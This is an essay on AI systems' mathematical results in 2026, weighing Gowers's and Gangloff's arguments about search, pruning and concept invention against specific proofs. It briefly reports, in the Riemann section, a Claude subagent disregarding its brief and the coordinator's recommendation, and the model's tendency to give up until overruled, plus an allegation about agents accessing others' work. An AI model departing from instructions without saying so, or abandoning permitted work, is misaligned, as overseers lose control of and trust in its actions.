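Three other methods require a sense of whether the work is making progress. A mathematician can leave the object unspecified and use the attempted proof to work out what conditions the object must satisfy. They can also try to prove that no such object exists and study where the proof fails, or make a guess, work out what is wrong with it and guess again. Gowers doesn't put the eighth method, combining standard examples using standard constructions, in either group. If he is right, models find so many counterexamples because broad, low-effort search often turns them up.

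### Pruning and "nose"

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with ten plausible options at each step. The search tree has 10²⁰ complete paths, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. If it could reject seven of the ten options at each step, about 3.5 billion paths (3²⁰) would remain, and it would finish in under four seconds. A person can't try 3.5 billion paths, so a mathematician who finds such a proof must have rejected far more options. An average of 1.5 options per step would leave about 3,300 paths.

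In a deep search tree, speed helps much less than pruning. With ten options per step, a machine a million times faster than a person can search only six steps deeper. But in a shallow tree, a fast machine may find a solution without pruning, and Gowers suspects that many of the models' successes so far came about this way.

He calls the ability to tell when one is making progress "nose". An earlier model had impressed him: in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (May 2026), he reported that it had produced PhD-level research in an hour or so with no serious mathematical help from him. But when he discussed open problems with its successor, GPT-5.6 Pro, it often proposed approaches that looked much less promising once he had thought about them. It also tended to say that it had reduced the problem to a narrower and more precise question, which he writes sounds like progress "until it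 has happened five times".

Gowers gives two reasons why a nose for promising directions might not simply emerge as models grow. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models have little data on which directions are worth pursuing. And a model with enough compute to search widely has less need to rule out directions early. He concedes that human mathematicians don't learn much about research from published proofs either, and that they learn by doing it.

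But models now also learn by doing. In reinforcement learning, each attempt has a limited number of tokens, so a model that spends them on dead ends will succeed less often. Current training should already reward some pruning of unpromising approaches, at least on problems the model sometimes solves. Gowers himself doesn't rule out that within a year or two models will judge which approaches are promising as well as humans do.

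Pruning can also discard the solution, which his account mostly leaves out. Suppose a mathematician has a 95% chance of keeping the right option at each step. After 20 steps, the chance that the solution is still in the tree is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If everyone in a field learns the same habits, they may all discard the same branch. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, describes how a model working on Erdős problem 1196 took a route that mathematicians' conventions had led them to pass over. Castelvecchi also thinks that models still mostly rework techniques from the literature. That is compatible with the Erdős result, because a familiar technique can be new to a problem where nobody thought to try it.

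### The unit distance and Jacobian counterexamples

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among n points in the plane, that can be one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid gives more. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid, in the sense that for any ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

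An unreleased OpenAI model refuted this in May 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, states that for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model's proof didn't give a value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed that 0.014 works. Although n^0.014 is only about 25 when n is 10¹⁰⁰, the conjecture had ruled out any fixed δ above zero.

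The construction treats points in the plane as complex numbers. Adding a complex number of absolute value 1 moves a point by exactly one unit, so an arrangement with many unit pairs needs many such numbers that, when added to one of its points, often give another. For the square grid, these numbers are built from ordinary fractions and the square root of minus one. The model used more elaborate number systems from algebraic number theory. A pigeonhole argument (if there are more objects than boxes, two must share a box) shows that these systems contain many numbers of absolute value 1 whose denominators are not too large. Number theorists had used similar arguments before, but nobody had used one to refute the conjecture.

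Experts called the method "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Gowers wrote that no previous AI proof had come close to the standard of this one. Other mathematicians also found the ideas useful. By August OpenAI had listed five follow-up papers. In one of them, Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov refute another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

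This result doesn't look much like wide search on a single problem. Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* quotes OpenAI as stressing that the proof came from a general-purpose model and not from a scaffold built to search through proof strategies. The model produced the mathematics in one go, so any searching took place in its chain of thought. The breadth may have come from the number of problems, since OpenAI was testing the model on open problems when the model found the proof. Logic Matters also prints a reader's suggestion that people missed the counterexample partly because they believed the conjecture, which would mean they had ruled out the approach that worked.

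The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is that a map defined by polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. The determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), is also polynomial.

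In July 2026 Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic, found a counterexample in three dimensions. It consists of three polynomials in three variables whose determinant is a nonzero constant but whose map has no inverse. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. Over the complex numbers, any such map must send two different points to the same place, so it is easy to check by computing the determinant and substituting the two points.

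Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, suggests that the model combined a learned intuition with extensive computation to find the right map among a vast number of possibilities. Computation alone can't have been enough, because three polynomials of degree up to four in three variables have 105 coefficients between them, which gives about 10⁵⁰ candidates even if each coefficient may only be −1, 0 or 1. One expert quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge also thought it "highly unlikely" that the model had found the map by brute force. We can't tell from the finished map whether known algebra or a sense of where to look narrowed the search.

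### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Four of them are examples or counterexamples:

- a non-sofic group
- groups that refute Connes's rigidity conjecture
- colourings that raise the multicolour Ramsey numbers
- graphs that refute two conjectures in extremal graph theory

The other six are theorems of the more usual kind, including upper limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions, a lower bound on the size of certain arithmetic circuits and a proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture. Because most of the ten are not counterexamples, Gowers's observation is about which results became famous.

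OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it tried without finding a solution. If the $2,000 covers only the successful runs, the whole search may have cost far more. Still, an average of about $200 per problem suggests that the successful runs used a fairly modest amount of computation.

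The non-sofic group answers the question, which goes back to Mikhail Gromov in 1999, of whether every group is sofic. A group is a collection of operations, such as the symmetries of an object, that one can combine and undo. It is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes (Rényi Institute, 2026). For more than 25 years, nobody knew of a group that wasn't sofic.

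The proof combines two earlier theorems with a well-known group, Thompson's group V. Gábor Kun had shown that a finite imitation of a group with a rigidity property called (T) breaks up into expanders, which are networks without bottlenecks. Kun and Andreas Thom had then shown that if the imitation sits on a single expander, then for any group that commutes with the first, each finite part of its multiplication table must fit exactly into a finite group. V doesn't fit in this way, so a sofic group containing V and a suitable partner that commutes with it would lead to a contradiction if the partner's imitation sat on a single expander. But the Kun–Thom theorem can't be applied directly, because it needs a single expander and Kun's theorem gives many separate ones.

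The model closed this gap using matrices over the binary Leavitt algebra, a number system that, unusually, has the same structure as the two-by-two matrices over itself. A group built from such matrices contains smaller copies of parts of itself. By comparing these copies, the model could match expanders with one another and extract a single expander that carried both V and its partner.

OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, which a model wrote from the unpublished chains of thought, describes the detours. At one stage the sizes M of the expanders varied so widely that small errors could pile up without limit. The model first sorted the sizes on a logarithmic scale with randomly placed boundaries. It later found a simpler method, replacing M with M/(M + m), where m is a median size. This quantity lies between 0 and 1, so the errors can't accumulate in the same way.

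The Rényi Institute, where Kun works, credits the model with the method of matching the expanders, and credits Kun and Thom with the two main inputs, theorems from 2016 and 2019. *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (2026) cites these theorems to dispute OpenAI's claim that the problem had seen no progress for at least a decade. It also gives another construction that avoids Leavitt algebras. Gowers adds that mathematicians had already proposed several ways to build a non-sofic group and that few experts, if any, firmly believed that all groups were sofic. This fits Gowers's picture of the model as a well-read solver that supplies a missing link.

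Sandhu and Thom soon used a different OpenAI construction to build a non-sofic group that is hyperbolic, part of an important class of groups with a geometry like that of curved space (*An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group*, 2026). By November, OpenAI had also refuted Kaplansky's direct-finiteness conjecture, which Gábor Elek and Endre Szabó had proved for sofic groups. *A Note on the OpenAI Construction of Counterexamples to the Kaplansky Direct-Finiteness* (2026) adapts that refutation into a new way of making non-sofic groups.

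The Ramsey result concerns colourings. Join every pair among n points with a line and give each line one of k colours. The Ramsey number R_k(3) is the smallest n at which every such colouring contains a triangle in a single colour. For two colours it is 6. Erdős asked whether it grows exponentially with k or faster. The standard way to get large colourings is to multiply small ones together, but repeating this with any fixed small colouring gives only exponential growth. OpenAI's model proved that

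$$R_k(3) \ge k^{k/3 - o(k)},$$

where o(k) stands for a correction that becomes negligible next to k. The right-hand side is roughly the cube root of k raised to the power k, so the base itself keeps growing.

The model builds its colouring from blocks, each lacking a particular set of colours. A line between two blocks gets a colour that exactly one of them lacks. A triangle with its corners in three different blocks can't have a single colour, because two of those blocks must either both lack that colour or both have it, so the line between them has a different colour. Triangles with two corners in the same block need a further rule, which the model adapted from work on hat-guessing puzzles by Alon, Ben-Eliezer, Shangguan and Tamo. Nobody could have found this construction by testing colourings, because the explicit version of the bound that holds for every k isn't useful until k passes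 about 10⁵⁸.

Gowers had worked on an equivalent form of the problem long before, in the direction that turned out to be right. Steiner soon extended the result from triangles to every odd cycle in *Multicolor Ramsey numbers of odd cycles are superexponential* (2026).

According to OpenAI's account of the chains of thought, the model tried both to prove that growth was at most exponential and to beat that rate, and both attempts showed that the same ingredient was missing. In one of the graph theory problems, it first looked for a proof of the conjecture, then turned to a counterexample after sustained failure. Gowers had listed trying to prove the opposite among the methods that need judgement. If the account is accurate, the model was already using this method with some success. But a model wrote the account afterwards as a readable story, which can make a search look tidier than it was,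 just as a published proof does.

### Claude's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis

Claude's work on the zeta function left a much fuller record of failures. The zeros of this function, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. Before AI proved it in November 2026, mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them lie on that line.

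In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, a coordinating copy of Claude launched about 60 subagents, separate copies that each received a written brief, worked alone and sent back a report. They ran 2,400 shell commands and thousands of numerical checks. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

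Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from the logs, sorts the 60 launches by what they turned out to be for:

| Purpose | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Supplied a core idea | 2 |
| Attacked the hypothesis without useful result | 30 |
| Helped the paper but not its main proof | 6 |
| Produced other results and tools | 7 |
| Checked and refereed | 13 |
| Wrote the paper | 1 |
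| Searched the literature | 1 |

Finding two good ideas after hundreds of failures looks very much like the style Gowers describes, but the work on the two successful branches fits that style less well.

One subagent had been trying to build an object whose existence would prove the hypothesis, but found negative quantities where the proof needed positive ones. The coordinator did nothing with this for twelve hours. When Sumner asked for more ideas, it proposed using the obstacle. Zeros off the line produce negative eigenvalues in a certain matrix, so a limit on the number of negative eigenvalues would also limit the number of zeros off the line. The subagent assigned to this plan concluded within an hour that it would yield nothing, because there were no negative eigenvalues in any range it could compute. An hour and a half later, according to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*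 (2026), the subagent reversed the idea and counted positive eigenvalues instead, which showed that at least half the zeros are on the line.

Sumner then wrote "Push it to 2/3". The coordinator had one subagent fine-tune the method, which raised the result only from 1/2 to 0.5066. It asked another to reduce the loss from zeros off the line, and recommended a technique that later proved useless for this. The subagent ran numerical experiments that contradicted its brief, did not follow the recommendation, and found a new inequality.

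Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, gives the argument in a later, stronger form. It uses a large symmetric matrix G, which can be computed from the primes. Each zero on the line contributes a positive piece to G, and each pair of zeros off the line contributes a piece with one positive and one negative direction. Let N be the number of zeros in some range of heights. The eigenvalues of G add up to about N, and their squares add up to about 1.3275N. If S is the number of zeros that lie on the line and don't coincide with another zero, the inequality gives, apart from negligible terms,

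$$S \ge 4\,\mathrm{tr}(G) - 2N - \lVert G \rVert^2 \approx (4 - 2 - 1.3275)N = 0.6725N,$$

where tr(G) is the sum of the eigenvalues and ‖G‖² the sum of their squares.

Most of the ingredients already existed. Hugh Montgomery had obtained two thirds in 1973 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, had shown that the part of his calculation involving primes doesn't need the assumption, and Enrico Bombieri had linked negative eigenvalues to zeros off the line in 2000. Goldston and Suriajaya had even isolated the remaining obstacle and asked what would follow if somebody removed it, which Claude then did. Yet James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". A solver can evidently build on known results and still contribute a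 new idea, because someone who knows all those results still has to find the inequality that joins them.

Anthropic describes Sumner's part as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". According to the logs, Sumner also suggested the initial ideas for three early approaches that all failed, decided when to widen the search, and set the target of two thirds, which the coordinator had guessed three minutes earlier. None of the mathematics that worked came from a person. But Claude was sceptical at first that it could make progress, and might well have given up if left to itself. It was rejecting possibilities too readily at that point, and Sumner overruled it without having a mathematical reason to disagree.

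The coordinator had a mixed record at judging which ideas were promising. It reviewed 106 ideas left over from the first session and concluded, correctly as far as anyone knows, that none was a partial proof. It also recognised that two thirds was a sensible target and that this method could never reach 100%. But it directed both of the decisive subagents to the wrong method, and its first reaction to the one-half result was "my prior is that it's wrong". The subagents did better. Each worked out why its instructions wouldn't work and used what it had learned to choose another approach. That is close to Gowers's method of guessing, diagnosing the fault and guessing again. One successful campaign can't show how often models manage this.

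### How to test for nose

Gowers admits that his guess is hard to test, because an idea that looks like the product of a model's deep thought may be someone else's, found in the literature. He suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have been partly shielded from published mathematics, and looking for what the problems they solve have in common.

Such a set could measure pruning fairly directly if its solutions had different depths. A model that follows b branches at each step needs roughly bᵈ attempts to find a solution d steps deep. If it typically needs 243 attempts at depth five and 59,049 at depth ten, it is following about three branches per step. If it needs 100,000 at depth five, it is following ten. The problems would be hard to design, because mathematicians have no agreed way to count the steps in a proof. Shielding a model from the literature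 may also damage the judgement that the experiment is meant to measure, since a person's judgement depends on having seen a lot of mathematics.

Gowers's other proposal is to change the training so that a model loses reward for exploring too many dead ends or for taking the answer from the literature. If a model of the same kind then solved deep problems that it could not solve before, its poor sense of which ideas are promising would have been a gap in training. The penalty would have to be set carefully, because a model that loses reward for every dead end may learn to avoid risky ideas altogether. Failed attempts can also be useful, as when two failed briefs led to the zeta result.

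He also says he would be convinced that models had cleared the hurdle if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem, which concerns sets with no three points in a line. That solution used a method completely unlike anything he had thought of trying. It far surpassed the previous bounds, and many mathematicians then explored what else the method could do. The unit distance counterexample had already prompted a similar burst of work, but in August he was still waiting for a proof that surprised him as much.

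Since then AI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. Both are theorems, so the models' most famous results are no longer nearly all examples and counterexamples. Gowers expected models to improve quickly and never claimed that they couldn't prove hard theorems, so these proofs don't refute him, but they make it harder to explain the models' success by wide search alone. Skilled mathematicians had worked on both problems for decades without finding a short route. If the proofs lay deep in a search tree with many branches, the models must have pruned well to reach them. If the proofs lay closer to the surface, generations of experts had discarded the right branch, and human judgment about which approaches are promising is less reliable than Gowers's account requires.

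## Inventing new concepts and constructions in mathematics

In an August 2026 paper, Gangloff makes the strongest case so far for an architectural limit on mathematical invention by language models. Even a system that searches well needs someone to decide what kind of object it should look for, and Gangloff thinks language models can't make that decision when the right kind of object doesn't exist yet.

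### Four routes to a new concept

Gangloff draws his evidence from the history of mathematics, where he finds four ways in which people have arrived at new concepts.

Reflexive mathematics turns something mathematicians already do into an object of study. In 1936 Alan Turing took the way a human clerk calculates by following a rulebook and turned it into a mathematical object, now called the Turing machine. He didn't need insight into his own mind, since anyone can watch a clerk calculate. Gangloff therefore doubts that models lack the data for this kind of work, because their training data contains more records of people doing mathematics than any mathematician has seen. He thinks they lack a reason to single out calculation from everything else in those records and define it.

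Analogical mathematics borrows an idea from science. In the 1950s mathematicians were trying to classify Bernoulli shifts, which are systems that behave like endless independent rolls of a die. They couldn't tell when two such systems were really the same one with different labels. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took over entropy from statistical physics. If the faces of the die have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

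$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 and a fair three-sided die about 1.58, so their shifts are different. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that shifts with equal entropy are always the same. For example, a fair four-sided die and a five-sided die with probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8 both have an entropy of 2, so each shift is a relabelling of the other. Gangloff is most hopeful about this route. A model that could experiment on a realistic simulation of the physical world, which Zahavy considers the missing ingredient in physics, might find such quantities on its own.

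In problem-driven mathematics, new concepts are by-products of solving problems. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Some of these equations, such as x⁵ = 2, can still be solved with arithmetic and roots, while others, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, cannot. Évariste Galois explained the difference by assigning each equation a group, which consists of the permutations of its solutions that preserve the algebraic relations between them. The structure of this group determines whether the equation can be solved this way. Gangloff argues that no list of solved equations, however long, would have produced this idea.

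The remaining route is to connect distant fields. In 2021 Davies and colleagues trained a machine learning model on data about knots, which revealed a strong correlation between algebraic and geometric measurements that nobody had linked. A mathematician then had to construct the theorem that explained it. Gangloff expects current systems to find such connections when people can already compute the quantities on both sides, but not to develop the mathematical tools needed to link two fields when nothing yet joins them.

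He also discusses conjectures that people adopt for the sake of what would follow from them. Suppose Fermat's Last Theorem were false, so that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some whole numbers and some prime p greater than 2. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey considered the curve

$$y^2 = x(x - a^p)(x + b^p)$$

and proposed that it would lack a property called modularity. Ken Ribet confirmed this, and Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, proved that curves of this sort always have the property, so the whole numbers can't exist. Gangloff holds that "there was no space of candidates to search until Frey built one".

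Frey's curve is a poor example for Gangloff's argument because it is an elliptic curve, a type of object that mathematicians already knew well. Yves Hellegouarch had also connected the same curves with Fermat's equation years earlier. If Frey's curve counts as a deep invention, then a new member of an old type can be one, and Gangloff can't use the distinction between types and members to separate deep inventions from others.

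### Gangloff's test and the mood of late summer

Gangloff suggests that a new concept can be recognised because it is typically short and opens up results that nobody could prove before, whereas a counterexample is typically long and specific to its problem. This test works only in hindsight. He calls his position a bet, which he would lose if a system proposed a new category of object, rather than a new member of an old one, and the category's consequences later justified the choice. As of August, he knew of no such case.

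Others had reached similar conclusions without the theory. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote in *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* in February 2026 that models showed little sign of building theories. On 1 September, in *Daniel Litt: The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (Li and Litt, 2026), he found some of the summer's results impressive, including the unit distance counterexample, but thought models still struggled with intuition, building theories and finding the right questions. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* likewise found no substantial new conceptual framework in any AI result up to August, though it guessed that one would come "sooner rather than later".

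Gangloff's premise rests on the pattern that nearly all the results were examples or constructions. Exceptions had begun to appear by then, and the famous theorems of the autumn are clearer ones. But a theorem can be proved without a new concept, so each proof needs to be checked for one.

### The Unique Games proof

A unique game consists of a list of variables, each of which gets one of k colours, and a list of rules about pairs of variables. Once you colour one variable in a pair, the rule allows exactly one colour for the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find one easily by picking a variable, trying each of its k colours in turn and following the rules to colour the others. This method fails if even a few rules have to be broken, because one wrong colour then leads to others.

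In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard at that point. For any small ε, and with enough colours, it should be NP-hard to tell a game where some colouring obeys a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from one where no colouring obeys more than ε. (A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.) With ε = 0.01, for example, no efficient algorithm could tell 99% games from 1% games unless P = NP. The closest earlier result, from 2018, proved this with 1/2 in place of 1 − ε.

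Much of the theory of approximation depends on this conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that it implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method is NP-hard. One such problem is to split a network into two groups so as to cut as many links as possible. The standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible cut, and if the conjecture holds, no efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP.

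Proofs in this area usually start from a problem that is known to be hard and translate it into a game. The translation replaces each value in the original problem with a long string of symbols, called a codeword, and a test compares a few places in these strings. Valid codewords must pass the test nearly always, and any other string that often passes must resemble a valid one. For many years the usual choice was the long code, which records the answer to every yes-or-no question about a value. With ten possible values there are 2¹⁰ such questions, so each codeword has 1,024 entries.

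OpenAI's model built a different code. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) calls the code's central device a "latent alphabet gadget". Roughly, a fixed non-linear rule computes each visible symbol from a much larger hidden value, and the test adds random noise to that value. The noise rarely changes the honest rule's symbol, but every family of linear rules above a certain rank is sensitive to it. The existing KMS inverse theorem then applies unchanged.

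Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, sent her first impressions to Aaronson, her husband, on the night of the release. She described a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, different from both the long code and its more compact relative, the short code. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI, and she had to ask OpenAI's Astra model to combine claims from all over the paper to learn what the gadget guaranteed. She still suspects there may be a proof using a more natural code based on half-spaces. First impressions can be wrong, but few people know the alternatives better. A Lean certificate accompanies the proof.

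Human experts also still had new ideas. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September, and he and two colleagues then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

On a strict reading, the gadget is a new member of a known type. Complexity theorists have used codes with tests since the early 1990s, and the model was searching for one for a particular purpose. But the long code was also a new member of that type when it appeared, and it became one of the field's basic concepts because people kept finding uses for it. The new code could become one too if somebody can state it briefly and use it on another problem. So far, it is unclear whether it passes Gangloff's test.

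Xie looked for similar devices in 38 of the 372 problem families that OpenAI released in October. An AI read each family, picked out up to three candidates, and compared them with earlier literature. Xie rated the Unique Games gadget "new", meaning that the comparison found no precedent, though the parts may be classical. Many other devices were new combinations of known ingredients. One applied a 1983 theorem on maps without approximate fixed points in an argument about amenability, a property of groups. Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze introduced in 2011 and which reshaped parts of number theory.

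Xie did reuse one device, a lemma the model had proved about circuits three layers deep, to derive a lower bound on the size of circuits of every fixed depth. Gangloff's test requires this sort of reuse, and it happened within weeks. But a lemma about circuits is not a new category of object, and Xie had gone looking for something to reuse. Xie also calls the novelty ratings provisional. They depend on how well an AI system searched the literature, and for some of the families the system made no fresh search.

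### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100. Algorithms faster than trying every choice had existed for decades, but they all still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs time 2^(cn). Researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

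OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. If m is the number of conditions, its algorithm takes time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The algorithm works for conditions of any fixed length and also counts the solutions. The fraction log log n/√(log n) tends to zero, so whatever c anyone proposes, the exponent eventually drops below cn. It does so very slowly. Leaving aside the constant hidden in the O, and taking logarithms to base 2, the fraction is about 0.97 for a million variables and is still 0.08 for 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them.

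Anthropic published its own refutation the same day. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) dates that discovery to 16 October, ten days before the announcements, so OpenAI's announcement can't have prompted it. Voss also reports that Anthropic's algorithm is faster than brute force only for problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, so it has no practical use.

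Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali simplified the argument almost at once, each posting a proof by 28 October that gives up some speed for clarity. By then Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed a further consequence, a faster way for an ordinary computer to simulate one that can guess correctly at every step. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reprints their statement on the use of AI, in which they take credit for the main ideas and call ChatGPT "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches.

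The algorithm is a faster way to solve satisfiability, a problem computer scientists have been designing algorithms for over more than half a century, so it isn't a new type of object. Yet it has both of the features that Gangloff expects of a new concept, since people soon found a short version and drew new results from it. Being short and reusable is therefore not enough to show that something is a new type. The result also counts against his expectation that recombination produces long constructions that are good for one problem only. Here a model working alone found a method that covers a whole family of problems and that researchers could restate in a few pages.

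The method has limits. For example, Computational Complexity points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

With the Navier–Stokes problem, people disagree about where some of the ideas came from. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu \Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0,$$

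where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in unbounded three-dimensional space, under a smooth force, always goes on moving smoothly. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it does not. There is a smooth force under which the speed becomes infinite at some point, and OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean.

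Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and his later work with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. They built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combined them into a solution with a singularity. By 2023 this had worked for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The final step was to find a sequence of layers whose combined force stays smooth.

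Two groups using AI attempted that step. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using models from several companies, had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations by 22 August. They were still writing it up when OpenAI heard about their progress. Buckmaster released their results on the night of 7 September, and OpenAI made its announcement about twelve hours later.

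Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of his and Alpöge's progress and then adopted their method for the full problem. He also appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to the work the pair had done using OpenAI's models. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denies that anyone used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. He says OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem by a completely different method, although its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to theirs. OpenAI accepts that rumours about the pair inspired its attempt, and it gives them priority for the Euler result but claims Navier–Stokes for itself.

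Other mathematicians have mostly credited the people who devised the strategy. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also credits Fan Zheng and notes that OpenAI's paper cites their work. It describes that paper as the product of mathematicians and models working together.

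Even on OpenAI's account, the layered cascade came from people, so the result isn't evidence that a model invented the central idea. The new singular solution is also of a type that mathematicians had been looking for. The dispute matters more for judging how much the model contributed to the final step. A rumour can help a great deal even if nobody passes on a line of proof. If a solver hears that a particular approach is close to working, it no longer has to work out which approaches to abandon, and Gowers considers that the hardest part for models. OpenAI's agents may have had this advantage even if they found every detail themselves.

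### Whether recombination has a boundary

After the October release, Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the equations of general relativity at Princeton, restated the sceptical case in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He accepts that many of the claimed results are correct but doesn't think they show an ability to invent concepts. Like Gangloff, he contrasts Abel with Galois. Abel settled whether the general equation was solvable, but mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof. Galois found the structure behind the answer, which transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks the famous problems suit AI because people have already stated the questions and developed the concepts.

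Klainerman then asks what loss function (the quantity that training lowers) could lead to algebra, calculus or quantum mechanics. The question is a good one, but the argument would also rule out human mathematicians. Natural selection never favored anyone's ancestors for inventing algebra, yet it produced people who did. He would probably reject the comparison, since he doubts that physical processes in the brain fully account for the mind. In that case his objection applies to every machine, not just transformers.

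Gangloff's version is more specific, but it faces the objection that every new definition is made from old ones. Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied permutations of the solutions of equations some sixty years before Galois, and the formula for entropy existed long before Kolmogorov used it. Gangloff concedes that all definitions are built from existing pieces at some level, and says his paper doesn't resolve what makes a definition genuinely new.

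That concession weakens his claim more than he admits. In a proof assistant such as Lean, every definition is a finite string in a fixed language, including the definitions of a group and a Turing machine. A program that listed all possible strings in order of length would eventually produce every definition. Recombining small enough pieces can therefore yield any concept that mathematicians can write down, so Gangloff's claim can't be literally true of what a system could ever reach. He could insist that models only recombine larger pieces, such as known lemmas and proof techniques. But a language model writes symbol by symbol and can write any definition, so he would need to explain why it never combines the small pieces in a new way.

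Listing strings is hopeless in practice. If the definition of a group takes 30 symbols from a stock of 100, there are 10⁶⁰ strings of that length, and nearly all of them are nonsense. A system needs some way to select definitions worth trying. Gangloff makes roughly this point when he says that exposure to a practice is different from seeing it as something to formalise. But this is an argument that the search needs guidance, which training might supply.

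Developers could reward a model for definitions that shorten existing proofs. A 20-line definition that saves two lines in each of 1,000 proofs would save 1,980 lines overall. Gangloff agrees that a system could score candidates by how much follows from them, and that some systems already do something close to this. He argues that the score is useless until somebody specifies what type of candidate to score. But "any definition that Lean accepts" is already a type, and it includes all the others that Lean can express. Such a reward might still favour handy abbreviations over deep ideas, and nobody knows how well it would work at scale.

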